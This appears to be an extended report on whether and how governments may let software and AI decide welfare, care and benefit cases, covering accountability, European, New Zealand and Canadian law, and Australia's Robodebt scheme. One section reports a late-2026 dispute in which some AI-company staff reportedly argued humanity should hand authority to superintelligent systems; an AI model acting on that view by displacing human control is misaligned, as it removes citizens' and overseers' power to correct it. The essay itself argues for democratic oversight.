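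This is convincing against a right that covers every decision, but less so against human review of serious ones. An agency can correct Taylor's record this week and still improve its software next year. Huq also concedes that he cannot fully answer the view that the state's moral claim to obedience depends on citizens taking part in decisions about them. The people who listen need not have the final say. Even if software chose Mrs Dale's hours, an agency could have someone hear her account, put it on her file and explain the result.

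Calo and Citron's argument is about legitimacy, or what entitles an agency to exercise power. The staff of American agencies are unelected, and the usual justification for their power is that legislatures cannot foresee everything and need bodies with the expertise and flexibility to respond. An agency that relies on a system it does not understand and cannot adapt lacks that expertise and flexibility. Calo and Citron conclude that such agencies undermine the case for their own existence, because a legislature could hire a software vendor without their help.

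*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* argues in reply that much writing on automated decisions confuses legitimacy with other values, including expertise and accuracy. It instead judges legitimacy by consent, democratic authorisation and public reason (roughly, the idea that the state should justify its power with reasons citizens can share). On the democratic view, an excellent system would lack legitimacy if nobody had authorised it, but a legislature could make a system's use legitimate by knowingly authorising it, even if officials had little expertise of their own.

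Calo and Citron also acknowledge that their examples come from lawsuits, which may represent either the worst cases or a small part of a larger problem. Officials could in theory become experts in their systems, but Calo and Citron are sceptical after two decades of failures. They want agencies to choose tools that add to their own expertise, and they do not want to ban the technology. Their argument is therefore much stronger against an agency that buys a product it cannot explain than against one whose own staff can test and change the software.

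Another worry is that when software drafts a decision and an official signs it, the blame for a failure may fall on the wrong person or on nobody. Whoever controls a decision should answer for it, but the official has little control, and the people who chose the software are out of sight. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who is blamed despite having little control a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

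Nevada's plan for rulings on unemployment benefits shows how this could happen. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), the state aimed to cut the time for each ruling from three hours to five minutes. Software would analyse the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend a result, which a human referee would sign or revise. In a seven-and-a-half-hour day, a referee could issue 90 rulings instead of two or three. If the software were wrong in 2 per cent of cases and the referee missed every error, he would sign nearly two wrong rulings a day. Disagreeing would also take effort, because he would have to revise the document and the agency would then investigate the discrepancy.

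However, assigning blame in a large office was never easy, and software can record who set each rule and when. Mitrou and colleagues hold that people always remain accountable and so need enough authority to control the system. An agency could address much of the objection by naming a senior official who is responsible for the system's errors and has the power to switch it off. Requiring a junior official to sign every letter would help less, unless that official had time to read the file.

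### Rules, repeated errors and lost skill

Designers who turn a vague statute into code have to decide what it means, and if no elected body approves their decisions, they have in effect made law without a vote. Colorado's benefits system contained more than 900 rules that had never gone through the public consultation American agencies normally hold on regulations. Calo and Citron report that the system ended medical cover for breast cancer patients by applying income and asset limits that no law authorised. It also required staff to ask applicants whether they were beggars.

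Frontline officials also make policy without a vote, as Lipsky showed, and their policy is spread over thousands of files where no legislator will find it. Code puts the policy in one place, but that helps only if someone outside the agency reads it. In Colorado, the bad rules took effect before anyone outside the agency had read them. A council could require its elected members to approve any coded rule that changes who gets what, such as one that halves the hours of everyone who lives with another adult.

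The effect of repeating an error depends on how soon someone finds it. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 care awards a year and gets 3,000 wrong. If officials make the mistakes at random, a person with a wrong award this year has a 3 per cent chance of another next year. If software makes them, the same 3,000 people, perhaps all those whose relatives work nights, may get a wrong award every year. Both produce 9,000 wrong awards over three years, but the software's errors all fall on one small group, with no chance that a different official will decide correctly next time. But if the agency finds the fault after three months, it can correct the rule for everyone after about 750 wrong awards, whereas no single correction would stop the officials' random mistakes.

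Repeated errors are therefore worse for the people they affect, but easier for an agency to correct if it looks for them. Sinclair (2026), in *Is the NZ government sleepwalking into its own automation scandal?*, warns that when automation fails, it fails "at speed and scale". She puts compensation for Australia's Robodebt scheme at A$2.4 billion so far, compared with a projected saving of A$1.7 billion.

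Sinclair also warns of "judgmental atrophy", in which people who leave difficult judgements to machines lose the ability to make them. Officials develop and maintain their judgement by deciding ordinary cases, which software takes over. After some years they may be unable to spot its mistakes, decide the hard cases or take the work back. She gives no measurements of the effect. Losing a skill also does little harm if nobody will need it again, as with adding long columns of figures by hand.

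The worry is more serious where the agency relies on officials as its safeguard. Officials would stay in practice if they decided some cases without seeing the software's answer, which Mrs Dale's council needs them to do anyway to find errors. Deciding one case in twenty this way would take about 5 per cent of the old staff time, so a business case that promises to save all of that time cannot include it.

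### What better technology would change

Some of these objections concern what software can do, so they should weaken as it improves. Others concern who makes the decision and who is accountable for it, and a more accurate model would not address them.

| Objection | What better technology could do | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| The system misses an unusual fact | Read whole files and ask the applicant questions | Facts that nobody mentions or records |
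| Nobody can explain the result | Give reasons that match how it reached the result | Whether the reasons are good ones |
| Old prejudice affects the result | Detect and reduce gaps between groups | Which gaps are unjust |
| No person listened | Hold a patient, courteous conversation | Any claim to be heard by a person |
| Nobody answers for mistakes | Record who approved each rule | Someone with the power and duty to put things right |
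| Designers make law | Express the rules in plain language | A vote on them |

Governments can remove some of the obstacles in the last column. They can already provide votes and responsible officials through law and good organisation, with quite simple software. Only the claim to be heard by a person places a direct limit on what a machine may do, and how much that claim matters depends on the decision.

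### A parking permit, home-care hours and a child

To renew a resident's parking permit, the council needs only an address, a registration number and a fee, so an official has little to weigh and the driver has little to explain. If the council wrongly refuses a permit, it can refund any fine. Speed and cost therefore favour full automation. The main ethical risk is a repeated error, such as when the address database omits a new street and the software rejects everyone who lives there. Residents need a phone number for someone who can fix such errors, but an official doesn't need to approve each renewal.

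The arguments conflict much more over home-care hours. Five officials might give Mrs Dale anything from five hours to nine, which is unfair to whoever gets the strictest official. But the points table doesn't account for her son's shifts, and people can reasonably disagree about what the law means by living "safely" at home. For a council with a points table, the best approach is probably to have software set provisional hours and an official visit with the power to change them. A very good AI agent might eventually choose the hours better than the visiting official could. Even then, no accuracy test could settle whether "safely" covers loneliness. The council's elected members should decide that, because it is a choice about what the public will pay for.

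Removing a child from a family is different because a mistake in either direction may be irreparable. Consistency still matters, since no family should lose a child because of which social worker visited. But the decision often depends on what has already happened in that particular home. Huq illustrates the problem with a laptop whose screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Someone who knows only that can reasonably guess that the screen is blue now, but someone who looks at it has evidence that depends on its actual color. A score based on similar families resembles the guess. Like a fraud flag, it may justify a closer look but not a finding against these parents. Huq accepts that the distinction can matter when the state assigns responsibility for a past event, though he thinks officials mostly use machine learning to make predictions instead.

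An agent that examined the medical evidence would partly overcome this problem, but the parents would still have a claim to hear the allegations and answer them before people who must take responsibility for the outcome. That claim is stronger here than in any other case discussed, because so much is at stake and the state cannot give back the lost years. Savings might be a reason not to hold a hearing for every parking permit, but they carry little weight here because there are few enough cases for people to consider each one properly. Software can still help by finding missing records or flagging similar cases that ended differently.

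### What the public accepts

Public acceptance matters in practice, even if it doesn't make a system legitimate, because a government may drop a system that works well if residents oppose it. Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at predicting which water pipes needed replacing. Huq recounts that the city dropped it in 2018 under pressure from residents and went back to having people choose, and then found far fewer defective pipes.

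Experiments suggest that people judge machines by much the same standards as they judge officials. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three studies in which people assessed algorithmic decisions in different scenarios, with different styles of explanation. Participants worried about arbitrariness, indignity and being judged by generalisations. The style of explanation mattered mainly to people who saw several styles. For people who saw only one, the scenario mattered more, and the paper concludes that there may be no best way to explain such decisions. Councils may therefore fail to win acceptance by rewording their letters.

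These studies predate today's agents by several years, and people's preferences may change. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, the law professor Cary Coglianese predicts that people may one day demand machine decisions, especially where officials make little effort or take years. He mentions eBay's automated system for settling disputes between buyers and sellers, whose users are apparently more likely to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. Unlike eBay's customers, however, Mrs Dale cannot go elsewhere, because she has only one council.

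Research on procedural justice found that people comply more readily with the law after an official has heard them out, though Huq notes that later work has challenged the evidence. Current polls are also inconclusive. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports broad support for greater oversight of AI, but a person can want stricter oversight of AI companies and still accept software renewing a parking permit.

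### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued about a much broader version of the same question. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reasoned, much as in the argument for driverless cars, that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, it would be irrational or even unethical to refuse it control.

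Mills also quoted earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people would want to hand decisions to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei had also said that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, rejected any "handover" of society, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

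Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, by Mills (2026), he opposes letting AI govern society but thinks it is clearly desirable in many cases to let AI complete a particular task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He would still slow or stop some uses. Castro adds that he wants AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and compares giving up self-determination for efficiency to accepting an autocracy because it decides faster. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its report.

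The distinction between a task and governing works well for a parking permit and for a whole government, but home care fits both categories. Setting Mrs Dale's hours is a task with a beginning and an end, but doing the same for everyone is governing, because it determines what the right to live safely at home means in practice.

A record of fewer crashes is good evidence that a driverless car should drive, because nearly everyone agrees on what a crash is. But people disagree about how many hours of care are enough, so a high accuracy score for software that decides this shows only that its answers match those of whoever wrote the reference answers. For Amodei's condition of democratic control to have any effect on such a system, elected members must be able to see the standard it applies, change it and withdraw the system, even if the system decides better than they would.

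## Which decisions the law allows a system to make

Software that matches the expert panel in every test may still have no legal power to set Mrs Dale's hours. That power belongs to her council, and public law limits how far the council can share it. Newer laws on automation also separate decisions a system may make from those that need a person. Some laws look at whether the decision involves discretion, and others at its effect on the person concerned or the risk of harm, so the same decision can be automated under one test but not under another.

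### Authority and fettering

A public body needs legal authority for each decision it makes. A statute normally gives a power to someone who can be held accountable for its use, such as a minister, a named office-holder or a council. Software is not a legal person, so nobody can delegate a power to it. However, British and Australian courts accept that officials may act in a minister's name, because no minister could personally decide thousands of cases. That reasoning may also cover some software, but it depends on necessity, so an agency cannot rely on it merely because software would be cheaper.

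In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered whether a computer-generated letter contained a decision. A tax official had entered details into a program, which generated a letter offering to settle Mr Pintarich's debt, including interest, for a lump sum of about A$839,000. He paid it. The tax office then told him that nobody had decided to waive the remaining interest, and two of the three judges agreed. In their view, a decision requires a person both to reach a conclusion and to announce it. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, thought the law should adapt to agencies that decide by machine. An applicant could also use the majority's reasoning to argue that a refusal nobody thought about is not a decision.

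Legislatures can remove this doubt. Since 2018, Sweden's general law on administration has allowed either officials or automated systems to make decisions. Austria, by contrast, generally requires a person to approve each ruling under its administrative procedure act, according to a 2026 draft from the Austrian Parliament.

An agency with legal authority to use software is still limited in how it may use it. A body with discretion may adopt a policy, but it must stay willing to make exceptions. If it applies the policy so rigidly that it stops considering individual cases, it has fettered its discretion, and a court can overturn the result. Mrs Dale's council may use its points table as advice, but it fetters its discretion if the software prevents an official from awarding more than five hours when he thinks seven is right. If officials may change the result but never do, a court could still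 find that they have stopped exercising their discretion.

### Rulings without discretion

Some legislatures avoid the fettering problem by allowing full automation only where the authority has no discretion. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act (Lexmea, *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*) allows it only if a specific legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". In German law, a margin of assessment is an authority's freedom to judge whether a legal condition is met, as when examiners grade an essay, while discretion is its freedom to choose what to do once the condition is met.

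The rule is strict, and agencies have made little use of it. *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026) gives only two practical examples, broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration. It reports that a ruling issued in breach of section 35a is generally unlawful but still takes effect until someone has it set aside. If the ruling also required discretion, which software may not exercise, it may be void from the start. Bavaria's 2022 law does not ban automating discretion, but authorities must regularly check that their algorithms are appropriate, objective and cost-effective, and must offer non-digital advice and hearings.

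Germany has separate codes for tax and welfare, and both are looser than section 35a. The welfare code, as published by the federal employment agency (Bundesagentur für Arbeit), allows a fully automated ruling unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. The agency must also consider relevant facts that a claimant reports and the automatic process would have missed. The tax code has a similar test, under which a return goes to an official if risk software flags it, a random check selects it, or the taxpayer asks for an official in a special section of the form.

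This looser test can allow more automation as software becomes able to handle unusual cases, because fewer of them then give a reason to involve an official. Under Section 35a, it would remain unlawful for a language-model agent to make a decision where the law leaves a choice, even if the agent weighed interests better than any official.

Chapter 8b of Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, published in the legislation database Finlex and in force since May 2023, allows an authority to automate a decision if nothing in the case needs individual consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The system must follow processing rules that the authority has drawn up in advance. The person affected must be able to ask the authority for a correction free of charge, unless the decision granted what they asked for. The authority may not automate its response to a correction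 request.

These rules do not cover decision support. The Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH) explains that when its system drafts a decision and an official checks and finalises it, the law does not count the decision as automated. A Finnish agency can therefore avoid the rules by having an official check and finalise each draft, however brief the check.

1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) quotes the central power in New Zealand's Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Act, which lets the Ministry of Social Development approve an electronic system to "make any decision, exercise any power" under specified provisions, with appropriate safeguards. The Act received assent on 4 June 2026, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026). The government passed it under urgency, a procedure that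 shortens debate.

That wording does not mention discretion, but the ministry's public explanation does. Work and Income, the ministry's benefits service, says in *Modernising our processes* (2026) that it will automate "rules-based" decisions, which apply clear, set criteria to the information it holds and require no discretion. It also says that the software is not generative AI. These commitments are useful, but a ministry can rewrite a web page more easily than a statute. Use of the power is already spreading. The New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026) announced that, from 1 July, a system would complete yearly reviews of two benefits for children whose parents cannot care for them. In September, the Ministry of Social Development's *Instrument amending Welfare Programmes* (2026) changed nine more programmes to fit the new Act.

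### When the facts are disputed

A rule can leave an official no choice and still be hard to apply, because someone has to establish the facts first. Under New Zealand's new rule on children who turn 18, the ministry writes to the caregiver 25 working days before the birthday to ask whether the child is still in education and financially dependent. If the caregiver does not supply the information, the ministry automatically removes the child from the payment. Nobody exercises discretion, but the software checks whether the ministry has an answer on file, while the entitlement depends on whether the child is still dependent and in education. If a letter goes to an old address or a reply lies unopened, the ministry can remove a child who still qualifies.

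*Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut but the ministry says some* (News Wire, 2026) reports a similar failure at the same ministry in August 2026. The ministry had wrongly suspended some people's payments because staff could not keep up with the paperwork from a 2025 law on yearly reviews. This was the second such failure in weeks. The government had just apologised to thousands of pensioners who missed their Winter Energy Payment, according to Oliver's *What's going on at the MSD?* (2026). That payment was not on the list of those exempt from suspension, so a review of one entitlement could stop another. The new reviews use some automation, but the backlog came from work done by staff, and software reading the same out-of-date files would have made the same mistakes faster.

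Vague legal terms cause a different difficulty. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer discuss the phrase "prevailing public interest". A German court can fully review whether such an interest exists, and if it does, the authority must act on it, so strictly the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. But simple software cannot apply the phrase, so some German scholars would read section 35a as excluding such cases. The provision's history does not support that reading. Conversely, an authority may have discretion in law but only one defensible answer in a particular case, and automating that answer may be lawful.

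Even a precise rule applied to undisputed facts can be unlawful. *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (Sales, 2025) describes *Johnson*, a 2020 English Court of Appeal case. Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes, falls as earnings rise, and the regulations counted the wages received in each monthly period. If payday fell on a weekend and the employer paid early, two months' wages could count in one period.

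Suppose the benefit is £900 a month, less half of any earnings above £400. A woman who earns £1,200 a month normally gets £500, or £1,000 over two months. If both months' wages arrive in the first period, she gets nothing for that period and £900 for the next. She has lost £100 and has to manage a month without benefit, although her job and pay have not changed.

The government defended the rule by arguing that automated calculation for millions of claimants needed simple inputs. The court held that no reasonable decision-maker could justify the hardship. *Johnson* shows that a court can still examine regulations that remove discretion, even when the government wrote them that way to make the system easy to automate.

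"Without discretion" is therefore a clear category for some rules but not for whole cases. It works for vehicle registration, where the authority's own records usually settle the facts, but works badly when the claimant knows something that isn't in the file. Finland handles this best of the three countries, because its test is whether anything in the case still needs individual consideration. In Mrs Dale's case, a Finnish official would have to assess what her son's night shifts mean for her care, and software could then do the arithmetic and produce the letter.

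### Effect on the person

European data protection law restricts automated decisions based on their effect on a person, regardless of how much discretion they involve. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.

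The last exception matters most to governments, and it largely lets national legislatures decide which decisions can be automated. Finnish Customs, for example, treats the 2023 Finnish rules as the law that allows it to automate decisions despite the GDPR's prohibition. It has chosen not to automate sanctions against its customers. Article 22 protects only people's personal data, so a company cannot rely on it when software refuses the company a licence.

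The word "solely" seemed to let agencies avoid the rule by having an official sign whatever the software produced. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023, in a case about Schufa, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. Schufa argued that it only supplied a number and the bank decided. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision when the bank relied heavily on it to refuse credit.

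The ruling concerned a private company, but its reasoning extends naturally to an agency that scores claims and has officials act on the scores. The ruling also makes the law harder to apply. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite a commentator who objects that the court replaced an objective question (whether a person took part) with an uncertain one (how much the score influenced that person). If officials stop payment in 98 of every 100 cases the software flags, they may be following the score blindly, or they may be checking each file and finding the score was right. The court set no percentage that would separate the two. The objection is fair, but the older test was certain mainly because it was easy to satisfy. An agency can reduce the uncertainty by recording what officials looked at before they agreed with the score, though whether such review works is a separate question.

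Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. As Sales explains, the general restriction now covers only decisions that use special category data, such as medical records. For other personal data, a public body can rely on any of the usual legal grounds for processing. It must tell people about the automated decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Most of the protection now comes after the decision instead of before it. This does little harm when the software wrongly refuses a parking permit, but someone whose rent is due may not be able to wait for the correction. When Sales lectured in August 2025, no British court had yet interpreted the new articles.

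### Degrees of risk

Other governments sort systems by how much harm they could do and add duties as the risk rises. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has bound federal departments since 2019, is a policy rather than a statute. Before using a system, a department fills in a questionnaire that produces an impact score, and the score places the system at one of four levels:

| Level | Expected impact | Who may decide |
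|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; brief and reversible | The system |
| II | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | The system |
| III | High; lasting and hard to reverse | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high; permanent | A person makes the final decision |

A system that scores up to 25 per cent of the maximum impact score is in level I, up to 50 per cent in level II and up to 75 per cent in level III. Departments also score their precautions, such as consultation and data checks, and a high enough score for these reduces the impact score by 15 per cent. A system that started at 55 per cent, in level III, would fall to level II and no longer need a person to decide. The deduction gives departments a reason to take precautions. However, consulting people about a system does not make a lost home easier to recover, so the deduction can remove the need for a human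 decision even though the possible harm is the same.

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for how US federal agencies use AI. It classes AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's rights or safety. An agency using such a system must test it before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and offer a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement. The memorandum does not reserve any class of decision for a person.

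The EU's AI Act does not require a person to decide on benefits either. It bans a few practices outright, but it classes AI that governs access to public benefits as high-risk, which permits its use under conditions. Sales points out that many of the duties fall on the company that develops the system, which must check its training data for bias and make the outputs understandable to the officials who use them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (July 2026), reports that an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for benefit systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until the duties for benefit systems start, Article 22 and national law remain the main limits on automated benefit decisions in the EU.

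The risk rules also differ in what they count as AI. The American memorandum and the European Act exclude software that only follows rules people wrote, while Canada's directive includes it. Such software can do great harm, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did, so a government that regulates only AI will miss many of the systems that stop people's payments.

### A benefit suspended for a missed appointment

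Suppose a law requires an agency to suspend a jobseeker's benefit for four weeks if he misses an appointment "without good reason". The agency's software suspends payment when a jobseeker is marked absent and nobody records a reason within five working days. Mr Ellis, who receives £100 a week, misses his appointment because he is in hospital. He phones on the second day and leaves a message, but no one records it. On the sixth working day the software suspends his benefit, which will cost him £400.

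The agency formally has no discretion, since it must suspend the payment if there was no good reason, but someone still has to judge whether there was one. Germany's welfare code would require an official to handle the case, because Mr Ellis has reported a fact that the software missed. The code also normally entitles him to comment before the agency takes something from him, though the agency can skip that step when it issues many similar rulings. In Finland an official would have to assess his reason before the system could rule. Under the New Zealand ministry's definition, the answer depends on whether the agency describes the test as "no reason on file after five days", which is a clear, set criterion, or as "good reason", which is not.

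Losing four weeks' income is a significant effect, so Article 22 prohibits the automated suspension unless a law authorises it with safeguards. Even if an official clicks to confirm each suspension, Mr Ellis could cite the Schufa ruling and argue that the decision was still automated. In Britain the agency could automate the suspension because a diary entry is not special category data. If the system also considers his hospital stay, it is processing health data and the stricter rule applies. British law therefore makes the decision easier to automate if the system ignores his explanation.

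In Canada, the answer would depend largely on how the department rated the harm. The department might rate a four-week suspension as short-term and reversible, because it can repay the £400, and let the system decide. If claimants were likely to lose their homes during the suspension, the rating should reach level III, and a person would have to decide. The American and European risk rules would not apply, because the software only follows coded rules. They would apply if the department replaced the software with a language-model agent that processed phone messages, though such an agent would be much more likely to detect that Mr Ellis was in hospital.

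| Rule | Where it draws the line | Can the coded rule suspend his benefit with nobody involved? |
|---|---|---|
| German welfare code | A reason for an official to act | No, because he reported a reason |
| Finnish procedure act | Individual consideration | No, until an official assesses his reason |
| New Zealand ministry's definition | Discretion | Arguably, if the test is "no reason on file" |
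| GDPR, Article 22 | Effect | Only if a law authorises it with safeguards |
| UK Act of 2025 | Effect and type of data | Yes, with safeguards, if it uses no health data |
| Canadian directive | Risk | Yes at levels I and II; no at III and IV |
| US memorandum and EU AI Act | Risk | Neither covers coded rules |

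## Writing the rules and the contract

Mr Ellis lost his benefit because somebody had decided to treat an empty field as the lack of a good reason. The law did not require that choice. Whoever turns a statute into software has to make many like it, because a program needs an instruction for every case, including those the legislature never considered. If the agency buys the software, the supplier may already have made these choices with other customers in mind.

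### Choices a program cannot avoid

The points table at Mrs Dale's council halves the care hours of anyone who lives with another adult, so someone has to define "another adult". The term could include a lodger, a son who stays four nights a week or a husband with dementia. The statute refers only to the care a person "reasonably needs", which does not settle who counts.

The software also needs a rule for missing data. Suppose the hospital leaves the question about washing blank on its form. If the software counts a blank as no need for help, Mrs Dale's 7 points become 5, and her award falls from four hours a week to two. If it counts a blank as full need, she keeps her four hours. If it pauses her case until someone answers the question, she gets an accurate score but waits longer.

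Thresholds can involve large sums. An applicant with 8 points gets eight hours a week, and one with 9 gets fourteen. Suppose 200 people who live alone score exactly 8. A programmer could lower the threshold for the top band from 9 to 8 by replacing one digit. Each of the 200 would then get six more hours a week, which at £24 an hour would cost the council about £1.5 million a year.

Finally, someone has to choose what the software does by default. Suppose the council sends 5,000 people a yearly review form and 500 do not reply, of whom 50 no longer need care. If the software stops care for everyone who doesn't reply, 450 people lose care they need. If it continues their care, the council pays for care that 50 people don't need.

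*The Automated Welfare State* (2023), a chapter on Australian social services, warns that automation can simplify such choices in a way that excludes or undervalues unusual cases and discretion. For example, it describes welfare software in Ontario that made caseworkers fit people into preset menus, which led them to devise complicated workarounds to recover some of their discretion. In Australia, the disability insurance agency planned to replace caseworkers' evaluations with scores that would assign each person one of 400 template budgets. The agency had a fair reason, since applicants with good medical reports had an advantage over those without. But critics feared smaller and less suitable packages, and the government shelved the plan in July 2021.

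An agency can keep these choices visible by listing them. For each one, it would record the words of the statute, the alternatives, how many people each alternative affects and who approved the final choice. The list would also show which choices, such as the £1.5 million threshold, need a vote by elected members.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed because of how it handled missing data and what it did by default. The law tied benefits to what a person earned each fortnight, so that help would arrive when income was low. But the tax office's records showed only what each employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole financial year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had for years treated a mismatch between the tax record and a recipient's declarations as a reason to investigate. Each year, its compliance officers took about 20,000 of the most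 suspicious files, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, required employers to supply detailed pay records.

In May 2015 the government adopted measures that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of the savings were to come from automating this work and extending it to 866,857 possible overpayments from the three years to mid-2013. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, later examined the scheme. According to its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department began to treat the tax figure as enough to establish a debt unless the recipient disproved it. If the recipient did not disprove it, the software divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights in the period and recalculated the benefit.

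People now had to account for earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had closed. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters because the savings depended on recipients using the website instead of talking to an official. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people had made contact, so the department could expect the default to apply to most of the others.

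The savings estimate was also flawed, because a mismatch did not prove an overpayment. Officials reasoned that hundreds of thousands of mismatches must contain hundreds of thousands of debts, but the 20,000 files that officers had already reviewed each year had probably yielded most of the money.

### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims no benefit. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights of the year and receives a benefit of $550 a fortnight. The first $150 of fortnightly income does not affect the benefit, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. She has declared everything correctly and owes nothing.

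The tax record shows $26,000 for the year, which the software spreads over 26 fortnights:

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | $550 |
| Benefit according to the software | None claimed | $125 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | $425 |

Her averaged income exceeds $150 by $850, and half of that is $425. Over 13 fortnights, the false debt comes to $5,525. The scheme could also add a 10 per cent penalty, which would raise the debt to $6,077.50, or 85 per cent of all the benefit she received. Replying might not help her, because if the website asked her to confirm that she had earned $26,000 that year, she would truthfully agree, and the software would calculate the same debt.

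Averaging can also hide a real debt. Suppose a man on the same benefit all year earns $300 every second fortnight and declares none of it. He has been overpaid $75 in each of 13 fortnights, or $975 in total. The software averages his income to $150 a fortnight, which is within the exempt amount, and finds no debt. The method is reliable only when earnings are steady and the dates are right. The Conversation's *Why Robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* reports that about 53 per cent of Australian casual workers in 2014 had pay that varied from one pay period to the next.

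In December 2014, before the scheme began, the department's own analysis of the 866,857 records found that averaging increased debts by 13.06 per cent, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). By late January 2017, the software had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those it had processed.

AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating these debts or notifying people of them. But having an official approve each letter would not have prevented the error, because anyone who applied the averaging rule to the woman's record would also have got $5,525. The important change was dropping the old step of asking an employer when it had paid her.

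### The advice the government did not follow

A separate body, the Department of Social Services, was responsible for benefits law. In November 2014 one of its policy officers wrote that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation and that he could not see how anyone would defend the resulting debts in a tribunal or court. The department's lawyers gave a shorter and more cautious warning in December. In February 2015 ministers were briefed that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and said that no legislation was needed. Cabinet's expenditure committee approved it on 25 March.

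In its 2026 report, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while the two departments were preparing the proposal, and that in 2017 another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. It cleared four other people, including the minister who had taken the proposal to Cabinet, and referred nobody for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

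The scheme's faults became public soon after September 2016, when the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably false debts. The government defended the scheme, and the Ombudsman strengthened its case that April by accepting in a report that the software reflected the law. Tribunal members cancelled debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned. The department corrected those cases but did not appeal or change its method. In August 2018 an outside law firm also concluded, in draft advice, that averaging was unlawful, but the Department of Social Services never had the advice finalised.

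Court cases brought by two people finally forced a change. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that an average alone could not establish a debt, and in November the government stopped raising debts solely on that basis. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

A class action settlement in 2020 led to compensation of about A$112 million. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Attorney-General, Rowland, said in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that this would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history if the court approved it. The Federal Court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Sinclair and Reuters' *Australia agrees to record $309m payout* (2025)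 both give a total of A$2.4 billion, which probably includes some of the debts that the government wrote off, since the refunds and two compensation payments add up to only about A$1.33 billion.

Reuters also reports that the Royal Commission found Robodebt had caused multiple suicides. The inquiry called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that departments attach to their budget proposals any legal advice on whether they need legislation, and document the assumptions behind promised savings. It also recommended that agencies open their software's rules to independent experts, and that the government consider creating a body to audit automated decisions. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms so far protect individuals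 better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

### When a purchase sets policy

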